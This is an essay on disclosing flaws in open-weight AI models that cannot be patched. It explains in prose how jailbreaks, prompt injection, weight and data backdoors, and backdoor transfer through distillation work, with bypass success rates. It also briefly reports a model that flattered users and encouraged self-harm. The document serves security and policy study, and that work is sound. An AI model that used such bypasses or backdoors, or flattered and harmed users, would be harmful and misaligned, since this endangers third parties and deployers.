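# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI models that cannot be recalled or patched

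## How flaws are disclosed and why released models cannot be repaired

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw that an outsider finds in a product. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who can fix it, they prepare a fix, and both sides publish at an agreed time. Software makers have worked roughly this way for decades, and government agencies now run the same process for industrial equipment and medical devices.

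The process fits some AI models badly. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download such a model, keep a copy, run it and alter it. If someone later finds a flaw, meaning any condition that lets the model break a safety or security policy, the developer cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. The finder still has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much detail to give, but the customs for those decisions grew up around repairable products.

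### From private report to public notice

A flaw in React, an open-source library that many websites run on, went through the whole ordinary disclosure sequence in less than a week. According to the timeline in React (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported on 29 November 2025 that attackers could run their own code on other people's servers without logging in. He reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the developers had a fix and began testing it with hosting companies and other projects that build on React. On 3 December they released the fix and announced the flaw, with a list of affected versions, the highest possible severity score and a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for a known vulnerability.

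The fix in this story is a patch, an update that removes the flaw from the product. The four quiet days before the patch were an embargo, the period in which a report stays out of public view so that the project can respond. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, about 90 days is the longest embargo that anyone accepts by default. The announcement was an advisory, a standard public notice describing a flaw, the products affected, its severity and what to do. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain ask suppliers to publish advisories that anyone can read without a login.

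A mitigation, such as a changed setting or a filter in front of the vulnerable program, lowers the risk from a flaw without removing it. In ordinary software, people use mitigations while they wait for a fix. Some hosting companies put temporary mitigations in place for React, but the React team told users not to depend on them and to update immediately.

The timing of disclosure depends on the patch. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes the ideal case in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The maker tells the reporter when the patch will come out, and the reporter agrees to publish on the same day. Waiting longer would gain little, because attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what changed. OpenSSF reckons that withholding the details after a patch helps for a few days at most, and often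 not at all.

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attempts to exploit the React flaw within hours of its announcement. The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say* reports that by the following evening, Amazon's security team had seen several groups linked to the Chinese state exploiting it. Some of the attackers used public exploit code that did not work, and one of them made 116 attempts in an hour.

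AI has shortened the interval further. Anthropic gave its models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and asked them to find the flaws the patches fixed. SecurityWeek reports that one model, Mythos Preview, produced 14 proofs of concept, the first in 12 minutes, and its first working exploit in just under an hour. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who think a single operator could now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

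Once a patch is released, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret, because users can protect themselves by installing the patch and attackers can work out the flaw by studying it.

OpenSSF advises projects that cannot fully fix a flaw to try to make it harder to exploit. If that fails, they should publish without a patch, describe any workarounds and continue working in the open, because "it is better that users know than not know." This advice takes up a few lines in a list of troubleshooting tips. That seems about right for ordinary software, where flaws that nobody can fix are rare, but in open-weight models they are the normal case.

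### Equipment that is slow to patch

Some products are harder to fix than a website but easier than a model that nobody can recall, because their makers can write a patch but struggle to get it installed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes online services as relatively easy to fix, since the provider can update most customers quickly. Software on people's own machines takes longer because each user has to install the update. Devices with built-in computers may need new firmware (the software stored in the device itself) or even replacement, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly, if at all.

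Industrial control systems are computers that run physical processes, such as opening valves in a water works, balancing the load in a power station, or timing the machines on a production line. Owners buy them to last, often for fifteen years or more, so a controller may well outlive the software practices it was designed under. Because stopping a controller can mean stopping the plant, operators save up updates for planned shutdowns, which may be many months apart. They also test each update first, since a bad one could halt production or hurt someone. As a result, a flaw can remain in most of the affected plants even after it is public and a patch is available.

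Implanted medical devices such as pacemakers and defibrillators are also hard to fix once they are in use. The device stays in the body for years, usually until its battery runs down, and replacing it takes surgery. New firmware generally requires a visit to a clinic, where staff load it with a programming device and check that the implant still works. An update that fails halfway can be a medical emergency, so doctor and patient have to weigh the risk of installing it against the risk of leaving the flaw in place, and some will reasonably decide not to install it.

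CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers both kinds of equipment. The agency collects a report, analyses it with the maker and coordinates a patch or other mitigation. Before it publishes, it may also arrange time for the people who run the equipment to obtain, test and apply the remedy. The public notice can therefore come after installation, whereas for ordinary software it comes out with the patch.

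These are the closest precedents for open-weight models, but they are not very close. A pacemaker's manufacturer can write a patch, the clinic knows which patients have the device, and most of those patients want it to be safe.

### What happens when a developer publishes weights

A model's weights are the mathematical parameters a program needs to turn a user's input into an answer. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send in requests, in which case the model is closed. Or it can put the weights online, as with Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having open weights if anyone can host it locally, inspect the weights and adapt them, for instance by further training. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers keep the training data and training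 code private.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which hinders casual misusers, but anyone more determined can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Businesses that have built the model into their products also inherit its flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread internationally, which makes the misuse of open weights a concern for many governments.

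In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same behaviour, OpenAI could have released a better one and asked everybody to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

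### Why a patch does not reach the copies

Zingg and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers cannot send out repairs for released models the way software makers do for their products. If they could, irreversible release would presumably be tolerable.

Most software patches change a few lines of code that programmers can usually find. Nobody can patch a model's weights this way, because there is no clear link between particular numbers in the file and particular behaviours. Developers can instead train the model a little more, either on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning) or with methods meant to remove a piece of knowledge (unlearning). Neither is reliable. The flaw may survive, and in some experiments the training only made it harder to detect. This last result is a particular problem for disclosure, because a developer could run its own tests, find nothing wrong,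 and announce a fix in good faith while the flaw remained.

Retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain that a particular vulnerability is gone. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and no developer will spend that each time a researcher reports a flaw. A retrained model would still produce new text by design, so it might give unsafe answers that were not in its training data, and Zingg and colleagues doubt that any patch could rule this out.

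Models also have no equivalent of the app stores and automatic updaters that deliver updates to phones and laptops. A copy may run on a machine with no internet connection, whose owner never hears that a new version exists. Many copies are derived models, which people make by training the original further, compressing it to fit smaller machines or merging it with other models. An update for the original may not work on a derived model, or may break whatever its owner built on top. A developer can instead publish a filter for harmful output, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

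Only some of these obstacles come from openness. Closed models are just as hard to retrain, and the difficulty is much older than chatbots. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A company that hosts a closed model is therefore often no better at fixing the weights than the developer of an open one. But it controls everything around the weights, so it can add a filter, block an account, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model, and the change applies to every user at once.

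Providers that have the power to fix a flaw do not always use it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw in hosted chat services that let an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of the network traffic. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had taken action on their own services. Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never replied.

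Whisper Leak was a flaw in how services sent their data, and they could address it while leaving the weights alone. Open-weight models can also have flaws outside the weights. The program that loads and runs the weights is ordinary software, and its makers can fix bugs by releasing a new version without changing the weights. Some models come with scripts, a few of which have turned out to be malicious, but reviewers can read the scripts and flag the malicious ones. Coordinated disclosure already handles such problems reasonably well, but flaws in the weights themselves are harder to handle.

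Zingg and colleagues say that their analysis rests on current methods, and somebody may yet find a cheap and dependable way to correct a model. That would solve the problem of repair, but not the problem of getting the correction into copies already released. Deployers, the people or organisations that run a model in a product or service, would often have good reason to install the correction, but a person who wants to exploit the flaw would keep the old copy.

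### What earlier policy work expected

Policy researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) anticipated part of this problem when they compared vulnerabilities in machine learning with those in ordinary software. They expected patches to be only partly effective, and to be expensive or reduce performance. Disclosures should therefore emphasize mitigations over patches and inform users as well as makers, since users would have to do more of the work of protecting themselves. CERT/CC had already run into a related problem when it published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. It was unclear whom to notify in advance because, as CERT/CC observes, the people who devised the method had not put it into anybody's product, and there was no list of those who had.

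CSET regarded attacks on machine learning as brittle, more useful as warnings than as real threats, and recommended that disclosures make a greater effort to include working exploits. This was a fair view of attacks on image classifiers, which a change in the lighting could spoil, but attacks on language models are much less brittle. Bengio and colleagues find that developers have made their models more robust and that attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate. CSET's advice about mitigations is still sound without the assumption of brittleness, but its advice about exploits looks doubtful.

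In the Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto were more concerned that organisations were adopting AI without knowing that it had vulnerabilities at all. They proposed applying existing disclosure and management policies to machine learning, and wanted US federal cybersecurity programmes to address AI explicitly. Companies have mostly adopted the first proposal, perhaps by default. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' disclosure policies and found that 82% of vendors had none specific to AI. Many simply add their AI products to those covered by an existing policy, and such policies are based on the assumption that the vendor can fix what people report.

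## Which flaws persist in the copies and whom they harm

Flaws in a model's weights come in roughly four kinds, which differ in whom they harm. A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is an input or a change to the model that makes it give help its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that somebody has planted in the model to appear only when a trigger is present. Models can also memorise private or illegal material from their training data and repeat it to strangers.

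### Who has a reason to install a fix

Zingg and colleagues point out that a vulnerability in ordinary software usually endangers whoever runs the program, along with their customers. We call this deployer harm. The operator of a water works or a patient with a pacemaker may put off an update, but they share the reporter's interest in fixing the flaw, and each one who installs the patch leaves attackers one fewer target.

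A safeguard bypass mostly causes third-party harm, in which someone misuses the system and hurts people who may never have used it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a bypassed model to learn how to make a biological weapon. The attacker holds the copy and will not install a fix. Even if 99% of users installed it, they would not prevent this harm, because they were never going to misuse the model.

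This is right about private copies but a little too strong about companies that host an open-weight model for others. Some of these models are now so large that few people can run them at home, so would-be attackers without the hardware have to use a host. A host can stop those people by blocking a bypass, and protecting its reputation gives it a reason to do so. But it cannot stop an attacker who has enough computers to run the model.

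| Kind of flaw | Whom it mainly harms | Who can act after release | Does a newer version help? | Does the flaw spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bypass | Outsiders | Hosts, for people who depend on their service | Not against attackers, who keep the old one | To derived models, and often to other developers' models |
| Prompt injection | Deployers and their users | Deployers, by limiting what the model can do | Yes, if it resists better | Probably, since most models share the weakness |
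| Backdoor | Deployers and their users | Deployers, by replacing the model | Yes, if the new version is clean | To some derived models, depending on how people made them |
| Memorised material | The people the material is about, or its owners | Hosts, by filtering answers | Only where people delete the old copies | To derived models, which may add private data of their own |

### Bypasses in two recent models

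FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI systems, published tests of two large Chinese open-weight models in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May, covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three different bypasses succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain, and none required expertise in machine learning.

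Two of the bypasses took about 45 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The third took 15 minutes because somebody had already posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without modification. A user who moved to the latest version would therefore have gained no protection from this public bypass. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to its safeguards between the two models did not address it. This is one bypass and one developer, but it weakens the case for waiting until the next release.

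The bypassed model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An attacker would have little use for a bypass that badly impaired the model.

In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found much the same in a model from Moonshot (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with a bypass it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%, across every threat domain they tested. They used the same bypass for every request, so once someone has found it, others can use it without any skill.

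A compliance rate measures how often a model agrees to help, but an attacker also needs the help to be correct. Moonshot reduced this model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This limits the hacking help an attacker can get by bypassing the model's safeguards.

Some developers protect their models better than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found a more than hundredfold difference in what it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass the safeguards of four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal bypass for less than an estimated $14,000. Both are closed models, whose makers can put filters around the weights, so this is weak evidence that weights alone could resist attacks equally well.

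A model can help people harm third parties even when nobody bypasses its safeguards. An assessment by the American and British government AI institutes, which NIST published, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, allowed it to help develop working exploits. In July 2026, Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reported a broader pilot in CTC Sentinel. His group graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to terrorism-related requests, with one attempt per request and no bypass. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and around a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Someone who finds this kind of flaw has no secret method to withhold, because anyone who asks the model for help will discover it.

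### Flaws that work against the user

Prompt injection is closer to the flaws that industrial operators know. Zingg and colleagues describe a seller who hides instructions on a product page so that AI shopping agents buy a more expensive item. The shopper loses money and so has good reason to want a fix.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, holds results for another open-weight Moonshot model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. The model passed 38 of 256 attempts in one automated test of resistance to injected instructions and 98 of 256 in another, which AVID lists separately. These tests measure whether injected text can divert the model, not how much damage follows. A diverted model with access to a company's email and bank account can do much more harm than one that can only write summaries. The deployer decides what access the model has, and can change it without altering the weights.

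Backdoors also tend to hurt the people who run the model or the customers who rely on it. Zingg and colleagues distinguish several ways a backdoor can get into a model. An outsider can put poisoned text on websites that developers scrape for training data, and a few documents may be enough. An employee can tamper with the model during development, or the developer itself may be malicious. Somebody can also alter the finished weights and republish them under the original name.

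A deployer who has downloaded a republished fake can fix the problem completely by deleting it and downloading the real model. To tell the two apart, the deployer can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published, though Zingg and colleagues note that not everyone knows to do this. If the training data was poisoned, the genuine model has the backdoor too. Its hash will match the published one, and there is no clean copy to download. A new version trained on the same data may well have the same backdoor.

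*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an experiment in which changing about 0.0002% of the numbers in the file for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was enough to plant a harmless test backdoor. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice of next word matched the original's at every position tested. A deployer who tried the model for an afternoon would probably notice nothing odd.

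Yet the planted change stood out clearly when Tanveer compared the weights with a trusted original. This comparison requires having that original, and it is most informative when the two files should be nearly identical. In a derived model, ordinary further training may have changed many of the numbers too, so the planted change may not stand out.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a reference copy and tried it on 22 models, five of them with backdoors. It identified four of the five, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean models only as suspicious. Because it cleared no models, a deployer could use it to decide which models to investigate first, but not to certify one as safe. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

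Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to find. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an attacker can plant backdoors that are provably undetectable, even to someone with full access to the weights. For disclosure, this means that a developer can rarely rule out a backdoor, although a finder can sometimes show that one exists.

Memorised material is harder to classify by whom it harms. It usually harms outsiders, such as a patient whose records ended up in the training data, but Zingg and colleagues point out that deployers might face legal claims or lose access to the model, so they also have some reason to act. Researchers have extracted training data from closed models by querying them, and having the weights makes it only slightly easier to test whether a particular record was in the data. Such tests generally work poorly on large general-purpose models and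 better on fine-tuned ones. If a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its notes and then publishes the result, the hospital has to deal with the leak, and the original developer may never hear of it.

Reporting this kind of flaw is also awkward, because the obvious way to prove that a model has memorised somebody's records is to reproduce them.

Deployers do not always act on a flaw, even when it harms them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for instance because their files could run an attacker's code when loaded. Safer file formats exist, yet 3,757 of these models were named in the code of public projects, and more than 5,000 projects named at least one. The flagged models were also the basis for 419 derived models and appeared in over 1,200 deployed applications.

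Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring patterns of code and found no sign in them that developers checked where a model had come from. A model's name in a program does not prove that anyone still runs it, and some of the code may be older than the warning. Still, a fair number of these deployers seem to have done nothing, even though they had a public warning and their own interests to protect.

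### What derived models and rival models share

A model derived from another model's weights probably inherits their weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that bypasses discovered on a released model carry over best to models fine-tuned from it, even private ones. Merged models can also be weak in ways that the models they combine are not. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), one bypass worked across merged models that shared a base, although the models that went into the merges were much more resistant to it. Testing those models separately would therefore have understated the danger.

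In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's ancestry affects which bypass prompts succeed against it. They used 25 collections of training text and ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, three separate times on each. They then made two safety-trained models from each resulting base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 small models. The researchers gave every model 3,212 bypass prompts, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and compared which prompts succeeded.

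A correlation of 1 between two models would mean that the same prompts break both to the same relative degree. Models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, models from separate runs on the same text at 0.811, and models trained on different text at 0.779. Sharing the run therefore mattered far more than sharing the data. The correlation for ordinary derived models is probably below 0.984, because their makers train them further in different ways, whereas the tested pairs had identical safety training.

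When a prompt broke one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to a model from the same run 75% of the time, and still did so to a model trained on different text 58.7% of the time. A finder who reports such a bypass to one developer has quite possibly found a flaw in other developers' models too. However, the models in this experiment all had the same architecture and safety training, so the chance could be lower for models from different developers. They were also tiny by current standards, with a billion parameters at most. The automatic judge overcounted successes, putting the average success rate at 52.8%, while an audit of its labels suggested 27.8%. Human labels on four of the models still confirmed the effect of shared ancestry.

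The severity of a bypass carries over from one model to another less well than its existence. Of 91 kinds of bypass, the most effective one against a given model was also the most effective against another in 67% of pairs from the same training run, and in 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. A severity score from one model is therefore a poor guide to how badly the same bypass affects another.

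Further training can make a model easier to attack than its parent, even when the training has nothing to do with safety. *NeST* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks on ten derived models from 44.5% to 53.8%. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families, the rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Both papers also offer repairs. SafeGene's add-on lowered the rate without reducing the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks, but 28.4% of attacks still succeeded. The NeST method repairs derived models by reusing what it located in the base model. If these results hold up, one repair effort could serve a whole family of models.

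Someone has to install these repairs. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes another repair, organisations that reuse fine-tuned models have to deploy, block or patch them without fully knowing how the supplier trained them.

Backdoors are passed on less predictably. Many small models are made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used teachers with a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, which made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Students trained only on a teacher's written output picked up almost none of this behaviour, refusing an average of 1.1% of triggered requests, compared with 0.75% for models not distilled from such a teacher.

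Other students were trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word. When trained this way on ordinary instructions, they refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average and 85.5% in the worst case, even though their training data contained no examples of the backdoor. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read those probabilities and distil from it in the same way.

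A student may also learn a different version of its teacher's backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared teachers and students on the real trigger and on six meaningless strings of the same length, using training data in which 5% of the prompts contained the trigger. In one set of Gemma models, the students refused less often than their teachers on the real trigger but more often on the meaningless strings (26% versus 14%). In one set of Llama models, the students still refused on the real trigger 97% of the time, but they refused on the meaningless strings only 6% of the time, compared with 71% for their teachers. The backdoor had become broader in the Gemma students and much narrower in the Llama students. A narrower backdoor is harder to find by accident, so a test that exposes the teacher's backdoor might miss the student's. Sumit and colleagues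 recommend testing both models on the same inputs.

Some student models learned the backdoor without a teacher, from training data in which 150 of 3,000 examples were poisoned. A warning about a backdoored model may therefore need to reach people who used the same data but never used the model.

### If anyone can remove the safeguards

One objection to taking bypasses so seriously is that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, and others have often done so already. Hadley's pilot included two such models, which third parties had altered and posted on mainstream download sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. He cites earlier work in which less than $200 of further training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%, and he notes that researchers have since removed safeguards from a trillion-parameter model. An attacker who can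 download a model that never refuses doesn't need a bypass, so reporting one would seem to add little. Zingg and colleagues similarly argue that hardening open weights may not improve security, because adversaries can cheaply undo the work.

The objection is mostly correct for a small model that runs on a laptop, but it is weaker for the largest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is too large for home hardware, and anyone who strips a model of that size still needs many computers to run it. A bypass works on a model hosted on somebody else's computers. Struppek and colleagues ran all of their DeepSeek tests through the company's own online service. Hadley rightly calls size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because anyone with the means could host a stripped model for public use from a permissive country. Until somebody does, though, a bypass is cheaper for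 most people. Stripping can also make a model perform worse, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed almost as well under a bypass.

Retraining also affects only the copy being retrained, while a bypass may work on a model's successor, on private models derived from it, and on other companies' products. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks developed using open weights that then worked on unrelated models. Some of the affected models may be closed, and their makers can respond. FAR.AI reports flaws to developers when they can patch them, so it could report such a bypass to those makers. Someone who finds a new bypass for an open-weight model would do well to check whether it works on any closed models before concluding that nobody can fix it.

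## When publishing a flaw that cannot be fixed reduces harm

Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can reduce harm even when nobody can patch it. Deployers who know about the flaw can restrict the model or choose another one, and developers can try to keep the flaw out of their next release. But attackers may learn more from the announcement than anybody else, so whether publication reduces harm depends mainly on how many attackers already know about the flaw and how much everyone else can do about it.

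### When secrecy works

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire's model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders.

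Disclosing a flaw makes sense when it helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, as in open-source programming. If disclosure would mostly help attackers, secrecy makes sense, as it does for armies. Information that would greatly help both sides is best shared only among defenders who trust each other. Disclosure makes little difference when the information is effectively public already.

Flaws in open-weight models can fall under any of these categories. A warning that a popular download contains a backdoor is a good candidate for openness, since deployers can delete the file and attackers learn little they can use. A little-known safeguard bypass looks more like a military secret, because the method is all an attacker needs and nobody can block it in copies people have already downloaded.

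Swire also explained why secrecy usually works better for armies than for programmers. An army that hides its land mines gets much of the benefit the first time an enemy walks into the field. Someone attacking a firewall can try repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt. Swire's early draft of the model, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), also covered how attackers pass on what they have learned.

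Open-weight models are an extreme case of this. An attacker with a copy can keep trying prompts, with no provider to notice the attempts or close the account. By Swire's reasoning, a secret about a model's weights should not last very long.

It is hard to judge how long withholding a flaw remains useful. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that nobody can easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that people who guess too low make bad decisions. He added that attackers may need only enough detail to get started. Swire agreed that the estimate is difficult, and replied that if attackers need so little, there is less reason to withhold.

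Swire expected disclosure to help defenders most when many of them are outside the organisation, when the information cannot be sent only to friendly parties, and when nobody can order the defenders to act. Deployers of an open-weight model fit this description fairly well, which favours publishing flaws they want to protect themselves against, such as backdoors and prompt injection.

The economists Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat disclosure policy as the choice of a protected period, during which the vendor can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of this period affects how quickly the vendor produces the patch and how good the patch is. A vendor that bears only part of the losses from attacks may take longer than its customers would like, and a deadline can speed it up.

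The developer of an open-weight model may have no fix to release by the disclosure deadline. A delay before publication may still be worthwhile, because the developer could use it to warn hosting companies or prepare a filter. Once that work is done, waiting longer only keeps the flaw secret, which helps less if attackers are likely to find it anyway.

### Whether AI should borrow the norms of software security

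In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, both critics of the delay, rebuilt the model to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them pointed out that in computer security, software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

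Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers were borrowing ideas about disclosure from software security too freely. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because patches are quick, complete and easy to distribute, and because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. If those conditions do not hold, the case for publishing is much weaker.

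Shevlane and Dafoe thought the conditions often fail in AI, because people can use it to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on everyone's calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

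Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research that others could misuse and did not consider flaws in released models, but their argument fits safeguard bypasses fairly well. They say that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For a bypass that only requires pasting in text, this zone includes people with almost no skill. The argument fits backdoors less well, because defenders can do more about them.

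Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a flaw in door locks that is a closer precedent than most software flaws. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Blaze said the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method.

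Schneier defended publication in *Locks and Full Disclosure*. He wrote that hackers have already passed a computer flaw around by the time the press reports it, because attackers do not keep secrecy agreements. He also thought the public could not judge officials' security measures if the details were secret. Granick (2005) was more worried about research. In *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, she warned that restrictions could hold back computer security, and noted that scientists in other fields had rejected similar proposals or adopted only narrow, voluntary limits.

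Schneier's first point is true of some flaws and false of others, so whoever finds a flaw has to ask how widely it is known. Shevlane and Dafoe reply similarly to people who say that attackers could do the research themselves. Some state agencies probably could, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power, and rebuilding something from a published paper is far easier than having the original idea.

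Granick's point is harder to dismiss because developers can only avoid a weakness they know about, and private reports are unlikely to reach everyone who trains or alters a model.

### A worked example

A small calculation illustrates how these considerations fit together. The formula does not come from any of the works above, and the numbers are guesses.

- *h* is the monthly harm if every capable attacker could use the flaw on unprotected targets.
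- *p* is the share of those attackers who can use it already.
- *q* is the share who can use it after publication.
- *m* is the share of the harm that mitigations prevent once the flaw is public.
- *b* is the monthly harm that publication averts because people choose models more carefully and developers build better ones later.

If the finder stays silent, the attackers who can already use the flaw cause harm of *ph* a month. If the finder publishes, more attackers can use it but mitigations stop some of them, so the monthly harm is *q*(1 - *m*)*h* - *b*. Dividing both by *h* shows that publishing reduces harm when *q*(1 - *m*) - *b*/*h* is less than *p*.

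Suppose that *b*/*h* is 0.05 and that, to begin with, a fifth of capable attackers can use the flaw.

| What the finder would publish | *p* | *q* | *m* | *q*(1 - *m*) - *b*/*h* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an industrial controller, with a working exploit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | Wait |
| An advisory on the same flaw, without the exploit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | Publish |
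| An obscure bypass for an open-weight model, with the method | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Withhold the method |
| The same bypass when it already circulates widely | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Publish |
| A notice that a model contains a backdoor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | Publish |

Publishing the controller exploit would do slightly more harm than staying silent, even though operators can prevent 70% of the harm. Publishing would reduce harm if they could prevent more than 75%. Leaving out the exploit would halve the number of attackers who can use the flaw, which here reduces harm as much as raising *m*, the share operators can prevent, from 0.7 to 0.85.

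Publishing the method of the obscure bypass would make the monthly harm four and a half times as large. Only hosting companies can block the bypass, so *m* is tiny. The finder could still announce that the bypass exists and how well it works. If the announcement brought the same benefit *b*, it would be worth making as long as the share of attackers able to use the bypass rose from 20% to no more than about 26%. A notice that strongly hinted at the method might well push the share above that.

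Once the bypass circulates widely, publishing it leads to slightly less harm than withholding it (0.90 against 0.95). Secrecy no longer protects much by then, and the available mitigations prevent only a little of the harm. If they prevented none, publishing and withholding would lead to equal harm.

When *m* is zero, the rule reduces to publishing if *q* - *p* is less than *b*/*h*. The benefit from better choices and better models must outweigh the harm done by attackers whom publication enables. This benefit is the only security argument for publishing a flaw that nobody can fix or mitigate, but *b* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

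### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats attackers as interchangeable, but one well-equipped group might do more damage than thousands of amateurs. Silence protects less than a low *p* suggests if that group already knows about the flaw. If it doesn't, publishing could be disastrous even if only a few more attackers learn of the flaw. Where the possible harm is a biological weapon, I would put little trust in an average, and a finder should weight each group by the damage it could do.

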